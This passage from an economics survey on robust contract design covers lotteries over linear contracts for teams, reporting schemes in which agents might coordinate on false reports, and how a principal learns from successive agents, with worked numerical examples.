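Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, independently found the same lottery for one agent and extended it to Dai and Toikka's teams. The principal sets a top share for each agent, draws a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies every share by it, so the agents' shares stay in the same proportions. As with a single contract, two agents with costs c1 and c2 can be treated as one agent with cost (√c1 + √c2)².

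In the earlier example of two agents who can each succeed for certain at a cost of 1/4, the best fixed contract guarantees the principal 0.172 if the agents can affect each other's results. The lottery, which gives each agent a share of at most about 41%, guarantees her at least 0.373, so randomising helps with teams.

Peng and Tang conjecture that their lottery for a team is optimal among all random contracts, including nonlinear ones, but they do not prove that it is the best even among lotteries over linear contracts. For each of those lotteries, they calculate an amount that the principal is sure to earn, and they show that this amount is highest for their own. The calculation assumes that the agents play the equilibrium with the highest potential. The principal may prefer another equilibrium, so a different lottery could guarantee more than its calculated amount.

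Lotteries also change the comparison between piece rates and joint bonuses when agents work independently. Under a piece rate, each agent faces the one-agent problem separately, so a principal who draws a single piece rate at random and offers it to both is guaranteed 0.382 from each, or 0.765 in total. The best fixed contract, the joint bonus of 2/3, guarantees her 0.667.

No lottery that includes joint bonuses can guarantee the principal more than 0.765. Suppose both agents have the range of actions that is worst for the one-agent lottery. Whatever contract the principal draws, agent 1 considers only his average pay for a success and for a failure, given what his colleague does. Those two averages amount to a one-agent contract, and no such contract earns the principal more than 0.382 from an agent with these actions. Kambhampati's case for joint pay compares only fixed contracts and does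 not carry over to a principal who can randomise.

This lottery also gives both agents the same rate. Kambhampati points out that a principal who assigned unequal contracts by lot might still seem unfair once the agents knew the result.

### Asking the agents

The worst case arises because the agents know their technology and the principal does not. If there are several agents, she can ask each of them about it and compare their reports, which she cannot do with a single agent. In a scheme described by Kambhampati, the principal offers the best contract for the reported technology if the reports agree, and pays nothing, whatever the results, if they disagree. An agent whose colleague tells the truth would lose his pay by lying, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the principal earns as much as if she had known the technology.

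For example, suppose two independent agents each have only two options, to do nothing or to work at a cost of 1/4 and succeed for certain. If they report this truthfully, the principal pays each of them 1/4 for a success and keeps 0.75 per agent. Without reports, she could guarantee at most 0.38, even with a lottery.

But there is also an equilibrium in which both agents lie. Suppose both falsely claim that they also have a free action that succeeds 40% of the time. An agent with such an action would work only if he earned at least 0.25/0.6, or about 0.42, for a success, so the principal offers 0.42. Both agents then work, and each nets 0.17 instead of nothing, while she keeps 0.58 per agent. Neither gains by telling the truth alone, because the reports would then disagree.

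Both agents prefer this equilibrium, and they could reach it just by talking beforehand. Kambhampati accepts that agents who can talk are unlikely to settle on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them. If they avoid such equilibria, the principal needs a more complicated, multi-stage reporting scheme. If they could also make enforceable side deals, they could commit to telling the same lie.

This objection is awkward for the worst-case models, because they too assume that agents play the equilibrium the principal prefers. If she can rely on that assumption when she offers a joint bonus, it is hard to see why she could not when she asks for reports. Kambhampati's main reply is therefore that the principal in these models wants a contract she does not have to change whenever circumstances change. He quotes Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 1983 that a separate incentive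 scheme for every set of conditions would be prohibitively expensive, and that the parties often cannot observe those conditions without cost. Dai and Toikka's airline, for instance, would have to ask every crew for a full list of what it could do on each flight, and then write a new contract.

The reply explains why economists study fixed contracts, but it does not show that asking the agents fails. It is convincing for an airline with thousands of changing crews, but less so for a firm with two long-term contractors who could easily describe their options.

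### Learning from one agent to the next

A principal who hires repeatedly can also learn from her agents' actions. Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, studies a principal who hires a series of agents, one per period, such as gig workers from an online platform. After each period she sees the agent's action, including its cost and the probabilities of its results, and can offer the next agent a different contract. The latest version, from November 2026, allows any finite number of periods. The principal maximises the discounted sum of her profits in the worst case, and after each period she updates the set of cases she considers possible. What she can learn depends on how the agents' technologies are related, and Liu considers three possible relations.

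- **Independent technology.** Each agent has the known actions, but his other actions are unrelated to those of earlier agents. The principal learns nothing useful, so she offers Carroll's share in every period.
- **Advancing technology.** Actions never disappear, but new ones may appear. Once she has seen an action, she can count on every later agent having it.
- **Constant technology.** All the agents have the same actions. When an agent chooses an action, she also learns that no available action would have earned him more under his contract.

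With advancing technology, a linear contract is optimal in every period, whatever has happened before. In the last period the principal has nothing left to learn, so Carroll's result applies to the longer list of known actions. In earlier periods, a contract affects both current profit and what the principal discovers. Liu proves that a newly discovered action affects later profits only through its average output and its cost.

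Lucas Maestri's argument for a single agent then applies. It matches any less productive response to the linear contract with an action the agent might have chosen under the nonlinear one. The two actions have the same average output and cost, so knowing about either is equally useful later, and the nonlinear contract still cannot guarantee the principal more than the linear one.

With constant technology, a nonlinear contract can be optimal if the principal has already used one. Suppose work costs the agent 1/4 and yields 0 or 2 with equal chances. In the first period the principal pays a bonus of 0.6 for a result of 2, and the agent works, leaving her 0.7 on average. She now knows that no available action earns an agent more than work does under this bonus, so she can offer it again and be sure of averaging 0.7. A 30% share would cost her the same if the next agent worked, but he might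 have a free action that yields 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Under the share, that action would earn him 0.15 on average, more than the 0.05 he nets from work. Under the bonus, it would earn him nothing.

Liu shows that in every period, some mixture of a linear contract and the contracts the principal has already offered is optimal. In the first period she has offered none, so a linear contract is still optimal. If all her earlier contracts were linear, the optimal mixture is linear too. Walton and Carroll's general theorem does not cover this case, because what she learns from earlier choices rules out some responses, which violates their Richness condition.

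Learning does change the size of the share. Liu solves the case with two periods and one known action besides doing nothing. The table applies the solution to an agent who can produce 1 at a cost of 1/4, with equal weight on both periods.

| Technology | Share in the first period | Guarantee over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 0.50 |
| Advancing | 55% | 0.61 |
| Constant | 46% | 0.65 |

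With advancing technology, the principal raises the first share to explore. A higher share rules out more actions that would both earn her little now and be of little use later. In the worst case, the first agent takes an action that produces 0.67 at a cost of 0.07, and the principal earns 0.31. Having seen this action, she can guarantee herself another 0.31 by offering the second agent a 33% share.

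If the technology stays the same, the principal can also learn from the actions the first agent did not take. In the worst case, he responds to the 46% share with an action that earns him 0.228, so no available action earns more than that at this share. If she raises the second agent's share to 56%, he can earn 0.313 by working. The increase raises his pay from any action by only 0.106 times its output, so another action must produce at least 0.8 to be as attractive as work. She keeps 44% of that, or 0.35. Learning this way is more valuable if she starts with a lower share, because she keeps more of the output when she later builds on the first contract.

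The two effects also respond differently to patience. With advancing technology, the first share returns to 50% as the second period comes to count for much more than the first, because in the worst case she then discovers almost nothing of value. With constant technology, the first share falls to about 43% when the second period counts twice as much as the first, and stays there if the second period counts for more.

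Liu concedes that it is a strong assumption that the principal can see an action's probabilities and cost. One interpretation is that each period represents a long stretch of work in which she watches the agent repeat the same action. The model also excludes lotteries over contracts, which could raise her guarantee here too. The model has many agents, but each works alone in his own period, so the result does not show whether learning would favour linear pay for agents who work at the same time.
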